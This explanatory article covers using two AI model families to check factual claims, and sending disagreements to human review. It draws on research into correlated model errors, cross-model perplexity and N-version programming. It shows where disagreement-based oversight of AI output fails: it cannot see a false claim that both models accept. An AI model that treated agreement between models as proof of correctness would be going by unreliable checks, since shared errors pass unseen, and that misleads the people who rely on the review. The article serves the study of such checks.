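# Checking factual claims with two AI model families, and whether their disagreement signals a need for human review

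## How two models check a claim and when a person is called in

In cross-model verification, one AI model judges a claim or an answer that came from a different model, or two models judge the same claim separately. These are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the fluent text they write sometimes contains false statements. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Llama (Meta) or Qwen (Alibaba). A model acts as a checker when it judges whether a claim is true, or whether given evidence supports it.

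One use of two checkers is to decide which claims a person should review. Under a rule called a disagreement trigger, a person reads a claim only if the checkers' verdicts on it differ. Whether this rule selects the right claims depends largely on how often the two checkers make the same mistake, which the rule does not measure.

### One claim, step by step

The procedure starts by splitting each sentence into separate claims. For example, an invented history handout says, "The Suez Canal, which opened in 1867, spared ships the voyage round Africa." This sentence makes two claims, and the first is wrong because the canal opened in 1869. A checker given the whole sentence would have to return a single verdict on both, and "partly true" would not tell the teacher which part to fix. Each claim must also make sense on its own, so the first is written as "The Suez Canal opened in 1867" rather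 than "It opened in 1867."

Two checkers from different families, such as a Claude model and a GPT model, then receive the isolated claim with the same instruction to answer true or false. Each works in its own session without access to the other's verdict, because otherwise the second checker might go along with the first and its verdict would add very little. The teacher can attach a source, such as an encyclopaedia entry, and ask whether it supports the claim. Without a source, the checkers rely only on what they learned in training.

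A few lines of ordinary software compare the verdicts. If the Claude model accepts the claim and the GPT model rejects it, the claim goes on the teacher's list, and the teacher looks up the date and corrects 1867 to 1869. If both models accept the claim, the handout goes to the class with the wrong year.

The comparison doesn't require anyone to know when the canal opened. This makes the rule useful for claims that have no answer key, but it also means the rule can fail without anybody noticing.

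### Which mistakes reach a person

Two checkers can return four combinations of verdicts, and the claim can be false or true, which makes eight cases.

| Verdicts | If the claim is false | If the claim is true | Does a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | Both checkers are right | Both are wrong, and a true claim drops out | No |
| Only the first accepts | The first is wrong, and the person can catch it | The second is wrong, and the person finds nothing to correct | Yes |
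| Only the second accepts | The second is wrong, and the person can catch it | The first is wrong, and the person finds nothing to correct | Yes |
| Both accept | Both are wrong, and a false claim passes | Both checkers are right | No |

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a false claim, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1867", and a false rejection when it rejects a true one, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869". When the two checkers disagree about a claim, exactly one of them has made one of these errors. The person who reviews the claim therefore always has a checker's mistake to find, but the claim itself may well be true.

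When both checkers accept a false claim, they raise no flag, because their verdicts look exactly like two correct acceptances. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement the blind spot of oversight that relies on disagreement. Two mistaken rejections of a true claim also raise no flag, but they are somewhat easier to recover from, because an author who tries to correct the claim will probably discover that it was right.

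Two numbers describe how well a trigger performs. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate checker's false acceptances on which the other checker disagrees. Yield is the share of flagged claims that turn out to be false. If a trigger flags 100 claims and 30 of them are false, the yield is 30%, and the reviewer has looked up 70 claims that were true.

Two pairs of checkers with the same error rates can have very different coverage. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the weaker checker accepts 100 and the better one 50. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about 5 of the same claims, and the trigger will catch the other 45 of the better checker's mistakes, a coverage of 90%. But if the weaker checker also accepts all 50, the trigger catches none of them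 and coverage is zero.

These two situations differ in error correlation, which measures how far two checkers err on the same claims. A correlation of 0 means no linear association, and 1 means identical errors. In the zero-coverage case the correlation is only about 0.69, because the weaker checker also makes 50 mistakes that the better one avoids. So a second checker can fail to expose any of the better checker's false acceptances even when the correlation is well below 1.

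### Three designs that share a name

People speak of "cross-checking" for at least three arrangements, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

In one design, one model answers a question and a second model checks the answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, illustrate this with the question of what year the United States entered the Second World War. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answers 1942, but the country entered in December 1941. The researchers then run the question and answer through a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measure how much probability it assigns to "1942" as the continuation, without asking it for an opinion. The probability is low, which they treat as a sign that the answer is probably wrong. In other versions, the second model writes a critique in prose.

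In another design, two models with equal standing judge the same fixed claim, which neither of them wrote, as in the Suez example. Gorbett and colleagues study this design because it is the simplest form of the problem, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another generated. A rate of false agreement measured on fixed claims could therefore underestimate the rate in a workflow where one of the two models also wrote the claim.

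A panel of models instead decides by majority vote. With five models, a three-to-two vote produces the same verdict as a unanimous one, unless the designer adds a rule that sends close votes to a person. Two models that disagree have no majority, so one could describe the disagreement trigger as a panel of two in which a person breaks ties.

### Why not check everything, or ask the model how sure it is?

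Human review needs a trigger because people don't have time to read every claim. Gorbett and colleagues point out that models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,000 UK business decision makers for the AI company UnlikelyAI. According to TechRound's report of the results, staff in large organisations averaged 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and another 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its output. These figures are rough, since the respondents were managers and the sponsor has a commercial interest, but even half that amount of checking would be a real expense.

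A cheaper approach is to measure the model's own uncertainty. One measure is self-consistency, or how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A model that answers "1867" nine times out of ten when asked what year the Suez Canal opened is highly self-consistent but wrong. Another measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. The more widely it spreads the probability over candidate words, the less certain it is. Both methods miss confident errors, which are wrong answers the model gives without any sign of uncertainty.

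Researchers usually measure how well such signals work with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers, with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. There are four possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

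Gorbett and Jana measured this on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The answering model's own uncertainty had a mean AUROC of 0.59, not much better than guessing, while the second model's surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.73. For OLMo-7B, the model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.503, so it carried practically no information about which answers were wrong.

A model's confidence can be useful on some questions. On the trivia questions of another test, TriviaQA, the uncertainty of Llama-3-8B reached 0.859 without a second model. Still, the results suggest that a user cannot count on a model's confidence to reveal its errors, and that how well it does so varies a lot with the kind of question. The models tested were small, with 8 billion parameters at most, and the confidence of the strongest current models may be a better or worse guide to their errors.

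### Current use in firms and products

Some business leaders have started using one AI to fact-check another on their own initiative, although they know that both can err. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported in November on a study of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. Of these leaders, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

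Microsoft offers two versions of the practice in Researcher, an agent in its Copilot assistant that gathers information and writes reports. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as a built-in review step in which GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews it before the user gets the report. In Model Council, an early-access feature, GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time, according to Microsoft. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where the models agree and disagree.

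*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the launch post for these features, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points above Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. Perplexity Deep Research was the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The test compares two companies' whole products, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the second model.

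In April 2026 GitHub introduced a similar tool for programmers called Rubber Duck, a reviewer for its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI. A GPT model reviewed the plans, code and tests that a Claude model had written. GitHub reasoned that a model reviewing its own work keeps the blind spots of its training. In a changelog entry the following month, GitHub (2026) announced that Claude could also review GPT's work.

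GitHub tested the combination on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming problems from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The published comparison has no run with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so it is unclear how much of this substantial gain came from using a different model family. Part of it might come from having any second review.

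None of these products is quite a disagreement trigger. Critique uses Claude's review to improve the draft, and in Copilot CLI the main agent decides what to do with the feedback, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. Model Council comes closest because it shows a person the differences. But it compares two free-written reports, which can differ because one covers a point the other omits, and neither model has to give a verdict on any particular claim.

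People who have studied or built such systems disagree about how much a second family is worth, and their arguments fall into four positions:

- Models from different families catch each other's confident mistakes, so a disagreement is a good reason for a person to look.
- The families share too many mistakes, so a large part of what goes wrong passes with both models in agreement.
- Two models often differ in strictness, meaning how much evidence they demand before accepting a claim, and a disagreement may then reveal little about whether the claim is false.
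- A better checker, or better evidence for the checker to work from, removes more errors than a second family does.

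## The case for a checker from a different family

People who favour a checker from a second family point out that a model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal its confident errors. Gorbett and Jana's examples are a medical assistant that confidently names the wrong drug interaction and a legal summariser that confidently misreads a statute. Studying such a model more closely only shows how confident it is in its answer. Another model, trained differently by other people, may have learned the right answer.

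This argument works only if confident errors are common and other models don't share too many of them. There is good evidence that confident errors are common. The evidence that other models don't share too many of them is also encouraging, but most of it comes from experiments in which the second model answers the question itself. When researchers instead asked small models whether another model's answer was right, the signal almost disappeared.

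### From repeated samples to several models

The idea grew out of a way to check a model against itself. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model's answers will stay consistent if it has learned a fact and vary if it is making something up. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages, labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand, and found something false in about 73% of them. For each passage, they generated 20 more with some randomness in word choice, and asked ChatGPT whether each original sentence agreed with the new versions. On a measure where guessing scored 73 and a perfect detector would score 100, this method scored 93 at finding false sentences, compared with 83 for GPT-3's own word probabilities.

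The same study made an early attempt to use a second model family. Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences by the probabilities that Meta's LLaMA assigned to the words, but this method got 75, hardly better than guessing. They attributed this to models' different habits of phrasing, which can make an ordinary word improbable under another model.

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) also used sampling, but took the samples from other models. Its premise is that independent systems seldom invent the same false content. Eight open models (models whose weights anyone can download) each wrote 20 passages on a topic, and the researchers measured how far a given model's text agreed with them. Ranking ten models by this measure gave a correlation of 0.77 with a ranking built from ten established tests, compared with 0.66 for the self-checking method. In a variant that only asked the other models to spot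 errors in the text, the correlation was 0.57.

That evidence is about whole systems. Ranking ten models by how much they fabricate only requires shared fabrications to be rare on average, and a few of them barely affect the ranking. Checking whether one particular claim is false requires more than that.

### Errors that survive repetition

Repeated sampling can miss errors that a model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then draw 15 more answers with some randomness. If all sixteen mean the same thing and are wrong, they call this a self-consistent error.

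Sampling methods rely on variation among a model's answers, and self-consistent errors show almost none. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it detected Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

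Part of this drop follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, since they used nearly the same property that the method measures. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar split, with 0.80 to 0.96 for unstable errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for stable ones, and describes it as partly mechanical. But methods that don't measure variation also got worse in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the answer's own word probabilities, and from 0.76 to 0.63 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

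Larger models make fewer errors overall, but they seem to make at least as many self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors dropped markedly with size in the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama series (1 to 70 billion), while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

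Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the false answers from models trained to follow instructions, the model had already put substantial probability on the right concept. That share rose steadily with model size. The researchers attribute this to instruction training, which they say makes larger models commit more sharply to one answer.

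How common such errors are depends on the task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which covers seven benchmarks and four models, reports how often all the samples meant the same thing on questions that drew a false answer. The share ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of partly ambiguous general-knowledge questions, to 99% on financial summaries. Even at the low end, resampling would show no disagreement on more than a third of the questions that drew a false answer.

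Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If this rate were typical, comparing two models' answers would expose most self-consistent errors. But this is only one pair of models, and Llama is five times larger than Qwen, so it probably just knew the answer to many of these questions.

They then built a detector on this observation. A second model, the verifier, reads the first model's answer, and a small classifier learns to predict from the verifier's internal activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and a similar one from the first model's activations. For Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, adding Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Unlike a plain comparison of answers, the classifier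 has to train on answers already marked right or wrong.

Tan and colleagues also varied the verifier's family and size, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first model's activations alone gave 0.825.

| Verifier added to Qwen2.5-7B | Same family? | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 |
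| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.879 |

A verifier from the other family was better at both sizes, by about 0.01. Going from a small verifier to a large one improved results by more than 0.03. So the second family helps here, but a user who can make only one of these changes would do better with the larger model.

### One model's surprise at another's answer

Gorbett and Jana wanted a signal that needs no marked answers and hardly any extra computing. As in their Second World War example, the verifier only reads the answer written by the first model, which they call the generator. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the answer, the verifier assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

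Cross-model perplexity (CMP) measures how surprising the actual answer is to the verifier. For an answer of n tokens, with p₁ to pₙ as the verifier's probabilities for those tokens, it is

CMP = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how unsure the verifier is at those positions, whichever token the generator wrote there. It is the average of the entropies at the n positions:

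CME = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n, where Hᵢ = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum is over every token w that could appear at position i. The entropy is 0 when the verifier assigns all its probability to one token, and it grows as the probability is spread more widely.

Suppose the generator outputs "In 1867" as the date the Suez Canal opened, and the software splits this answer into three tokens. The probabilities are invented, and each position has only two candidate tokens to keep the sums short.

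| Token in the answer | Verifier's probability | The other candidate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.50 | The (0.50) | 0.69 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 19 (0.20) | 0.50 |
| 67 | 0.02 | 69 (0.98) | 0.10 |

The three logarithms are −0.693, −0.223 and −3.912. Their average is −1.609, and exp(1.609) is 5.0. A CMP of 5 is the value we would get if the verifier had assigned each token a probability of one in five. If the generator had ended with the correct "69", the CMP would have been 1.37.

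The CME is (0.69 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.43, and it would be the same for the correct answer. The entropy at each position depends only on the text before it, so the last token never affects CME. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, CME is therefore the same whichever letter the generator outputs. It can show that the verifier is uncertain about the question, but not that the verifier gives another answer a higher probability.

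Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models from five families: two sizes each of Qwen and Llama, and one model each from Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. They used up to 2,000 questions per dataset. CMP, the measure behind the MMLU average of 0.73 given earlier, beat the generator's own entropy in 12 of the 15 pairings.

In one pairing, with OLMo-7B as the generator and Llama-3-8B as the verifier, the mean CMP was 154 times as high when OLMo was wrong and Llama was right as when both were right. OLMo's own entropy hardly differed between the two cases. The signal depends on the verifier being right where the generator is wrong.

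They also compared CMP with simpler methods and with methods that need more compute. The table gives mean AUROC for pairings in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points. GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. TriviaQA appears both with and without a passage that contains the answer.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
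|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples of the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Asking the verifier if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

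The simplest use of a second model did best, or very nearly best, on every dataset. The verifier answers the question itself, and software checks whether the two answers match. For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers on which the models differ and the share of right answers on which they agree. The 0.90 on GSM8K could mean, for instance, that the models differed on 90% of the wrong answers and agreed on 90% of the right ones. CMP's advantage is that it takes less computation, since the verifier doesn't have to write anything, but that saving hardly matters for a teacher with a page of claims to check.

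Arithmetic probably suits this method because a wrong calculation can produce almost any number, so two models rarely give the same wrong answer by accident, whereas an MMLU question has only three wrong options. The verifiers on GSM8K were also often much better than the generators. Qwen-7B solved 90% of the problems, so it was almost an answer key for Llama-1B, which solved 37%, and the pair's AUROC was 0.985. But the AUROC was still 0.82 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which solved 54% and 61%.

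Asking the verifier directly was close to useless. This matters a great deal for the disagreement trigger, because a checker that returns "true" or "false" on a finished claim is being asked in the same way. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the result, since Qwen-7B solved nine in ten GSM8K problems by itself, yet its AUROC when asked directly about other models' answers to them was only 0.55 to 0.75. The score was the probability of an immediate "Yes", so the verifier couldn't work the problem out first. A checker that reasons before its verdict would probably do much better.

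Still, the result suggests an easy precaution. To check the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, one can ask a second model when the canal opened and compare the years, rather than ask whether the claim is true. This only works for claims that can be turned into a question with a short answer.

### Whether the family or the second model does the work

Gorbett and Jana attribute their MMLU results to differences in training between the models. On MMLU, CMP did not work better when the verifier had a larger accuracy advantage over the generator (a correlation of 0.12, indistinguishable from zero). Their best pairing used Qwen-7B to verify answers from OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size from a different family, and had an AUROC of 0.90. On TriviaQA with the passage, a more accurate verifier did help (a correlation of 0.63). Gorbett and Jana suggest that such questions require a verifier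 with knowledge the generator lacks.

Their results for single pairings complicate this account. On some datasets, the smallest Qwen and Llama models, Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B, were each paired with both a larger sibling and a larger model from another family as verifiers. On MMLU, the AUROC for Qwen-0.5B was 0.84 with Qwen-7B as verifier and 0.75 with Llama-3-8B. For Llama-1B, it was 0.82 with its larger sibling and 0.79 with Qwen-7B. CMP's AUROC was higher with the sibling in all seven such comparisons across the four datasets, although once by only 0.001. Shared habits of phrasing may explain some of this difference.

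When the researchers simply compared answers, the sibling's advantage disappeared on MMLU and GSM8K. Qwen-7B, the more accurate verifier, gave the better signal for both small models. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a second model, but much weaker evidence for choosing one from a different family. It did not pair two equally large models from the same family, which would be needed to separate the two effects. In the later study of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing across families lowers error correlation but barely changes how often both models accept the same false claim.

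More worryingly, in all five pairings where the two models' accuracy was within five points, the generator's own entropy was a better guide than CMP. The worst case was Mistral-7B with Qwen-7B as verifier on TriviaQA with the passage, where their accuracy differed by one point. CMP fell to 0.42, meaning right answers tended to be less predictable to the verifier than wrong ones, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Someone who pairs a leading GPT model with a leading Claude model is also choosing near-equals. Simply comparing the two models' answers might work better for such pairs, but Gorbett and Jana report that comparison only for less even pairings.

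They never tested a verifier weaker than the generator, and they expect the signal to degrade in that case. With two models of similar ability, this will happen often, since each is likely to be weaker on some subjects. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, however, 3-billion-parameter verifiers still improved the detection of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, but only by 0.01 to 0.02.

The other weakness that Gorbett and Jana acknowledge is sensitivity to wording. In the Suez example, suppose the generator correctly answers "In 1869", but the verifier gives most of its probability to full-sentence answers and only 0.01 to "In". With 0.80 and 0.98 for the other two tokens, the CMP is 5.03, slightly higher than the 5.0 for the wrong year, so the software would rank the correct answer as slightly more suspect. Comparing only the years avoids the problem, but longer answers are harder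 to compare.

### Adding disagreement to self-consistency

A user doesn't have to choose between a model's own consistency and a second opinion. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine the two, and they need only the text that the models write. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compute how similar any two answers are, with 1 for identical meaning. Three quantities follow:

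- Own uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's repeated answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of a group of models.
- The disagreement term is total uncertainty minus own uncertainty.

A model that answers "1867" every time has an uncertainty of 0 on its own. If its answers have an average similarity of only 0.4 to the group's, its total uncertainty is 0.6, all of it from disagreement with the group.

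Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included trivia, translation, summaries and arithmetic. To keep the comparison fair, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. Across all tasks, AUROC rose from 0.71 with one model to 0.75 with five. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts at once, where the mean AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.73. The study used only the first 100 questions of each dataset, so the estimates for any one task are rough.

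Taking more samples from the same model did not make up the difference. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave scores between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model, while a single answer from each of the five gave scores between 0.84 and 0.93. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding, because a model that strongly favors a wrong answer will keep repeating it.

Disagreement between models was most informative when the first model seemed surest. Among the 5% of answers it was least uncertain about, disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as the first model's uncertainty rose. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first was unsure, so this evidence suggests they skipped the cases where a second model helps most.

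The disagreement term was a poor signal by itself, with a mean AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54 on six of the ten tasks. This is partly because it is designed to leave out whatever the model's own uncertainty already shows, and partly because models can differ when nothing is wrong. The term worked best on tasks where the models got the same questions right but gave different wrong answers. It worked badly on summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. Combining it with the model's own uncertainty sometimes lowered AUROC, which fell from 0.73 to 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the stronger models on arithmetic. Hamidieh and colleagues suspect that weaker companion models cause such losses by disagreeing with correct answers.

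When the researchers replaced the models from other families with copies of the same model with random noise added, the gains were generally smaller. This favours real differences in training over artificial ones, although a noisy copy is a weaker check than a separately trained model from the same family would be. The researchers also paired Qwen2.5-32B with smaller models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA. The combined measure still beat the large model's own uncertainty, so a weaker second model can be useful.

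### Evidence from newer and larger models

Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people now rely on, but Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Adding disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement therefore helped, as it did with small models, but 0.58 is too low to be of much practical use, and both models are several generations old.

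Confident errors, at least, have persisted in later models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected, with 50 answers per question. In 77% of cases from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases.

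In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to work step by step cut this error rate from 39% to 28%, so the rate may well be lower for the strongest current models, which reason at length before they answer. In a smaller check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the largest model showed the same overconfidence. Ding also found that the two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain.

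For the GPT-6 generation, there is evidence about confidence but little about cross-checking. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five inexpensive judging models with two GPT-6 models. Most of the five were less overconfident than either GPT-6 model, and combining several of them helped when they complemented each other on uncertain cases. No one seems to have published a test of cross-model perplexity, or of plain answer comparison, on two of the strongest models of late 2026.

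The existing evidence is closer to an anecdote. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which AI models translated software from one form to another. The team had accepted a translation that contained an undetected error. They found it only after trying a second model to save money, because that model's version of one unit behaved differently. They now treat agreement between models as weak evidence that the code is correct, and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check it.

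## The case that model families make the same mistakes

Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions side by side. If their outputs differ, the system follows the majority or switches to a safe state. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs drifted too far apart.

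Some advocates of the method also suggested running two versions on thousands of test cases and assuming that the output is correct wherever the two agree, because working out the correct outputs separately is expensive. Both this approach and a disagreement trigger assume that separately made programs seldom make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had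 already undergone several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also noted that two earlier experiments had assumed the output was correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could easily have missed shared errors.

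### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. On that one input, two programs written separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs, which we write as E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², it follows that

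P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If every input is equally hard, the variance in difficulty is zero and joint failures are as rare as they would be if failures were independent. Joint failures are more common than that if some inputs are harder than others.

The same reasoning applies to two checkers. Suppose they judge 1,000 false claims, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard.

| False claims | Number | Chance that a checker accepts one | One checker accepts | Both accept |
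|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 5% | 45 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 55% | 55 | 30.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 32.5 |

Each checker accepts 10% of the false claims, so if their errors were independent, both would accept 1%, or 10 claims. The variance in error rate across claims is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225. Adding the squared mean of 0.01 shows that both accept 3.25% of the false claims, or about 32. The error correlation is 0.25, and coverage, the share of one checker's mistakes that the other catches, falls from 90% to 67.5%. Over nine-tenths of the shared mistakes are on the hard claims.

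This model treats all programmers as members of one pool, who find the same inputs hard. Two model families might differ in what they find hard. A follow-up paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to teams that use different methods, and shows that this makes joint failure less likely. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one team are also hard for the other:

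P(both fail) = E[θ₁] E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Suppose the second checker in the example also finds 100 claims hard, but a different 100. Each checker still accepts 100 false claims, but they now share only 7.5 mistakes, fewer than the 10 we would expect if their mistakes were independent. So the theory doesn't rule out a large benefit from a second family. The benefit depends on whether the families find the same claims hard, and we have to measure that.

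*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Failures overlapped across agents and languages, and many of the shared ones came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

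Even so, combining the programs was worthwhile. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. A second or third program can therefore catch many errors even when the programs' errors overlap far more than chance predicts.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard. On Helm, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for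 random choice.

These figures matter when software compares two models' own answers, such as the year each gives for the opening of the Suez Canal. If both years are wrong, the comparison exposes the error only if they differ. At Helm's average, it would expose 40% of such joint errors. The figures don't matter for a pair of true-or-false verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same claim always match. They also don't measure how often both models are wrong.

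Kim and colleagues then estimated how much a pair's features affect this agreement. On Helm, a typical pair from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. The estimate rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On HuggingFace, a common origin mattered more than accuracy. A shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture another 8, while two accurate models agreed about 5 points more than average ones.

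A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that accurate models would not score highly on merely because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the agreement between two models with the agreement of two independent models of the same accuracy:

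observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives option o, a₁ is the average probability it gives the correct option, and m is the number of options. The sum is over all of a question's options. CAPA is 0 for two models that agree no more than independent models would, and 1 for two models that always agree with full certainty.

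For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full certainty. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If both are right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6, observed agreement is 0.78 and CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.37.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. This makes disagreement a less reliable trigger for human review as models improve, because their remaining errors are more likely to be shared by other families. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how similar today's strongest models are.

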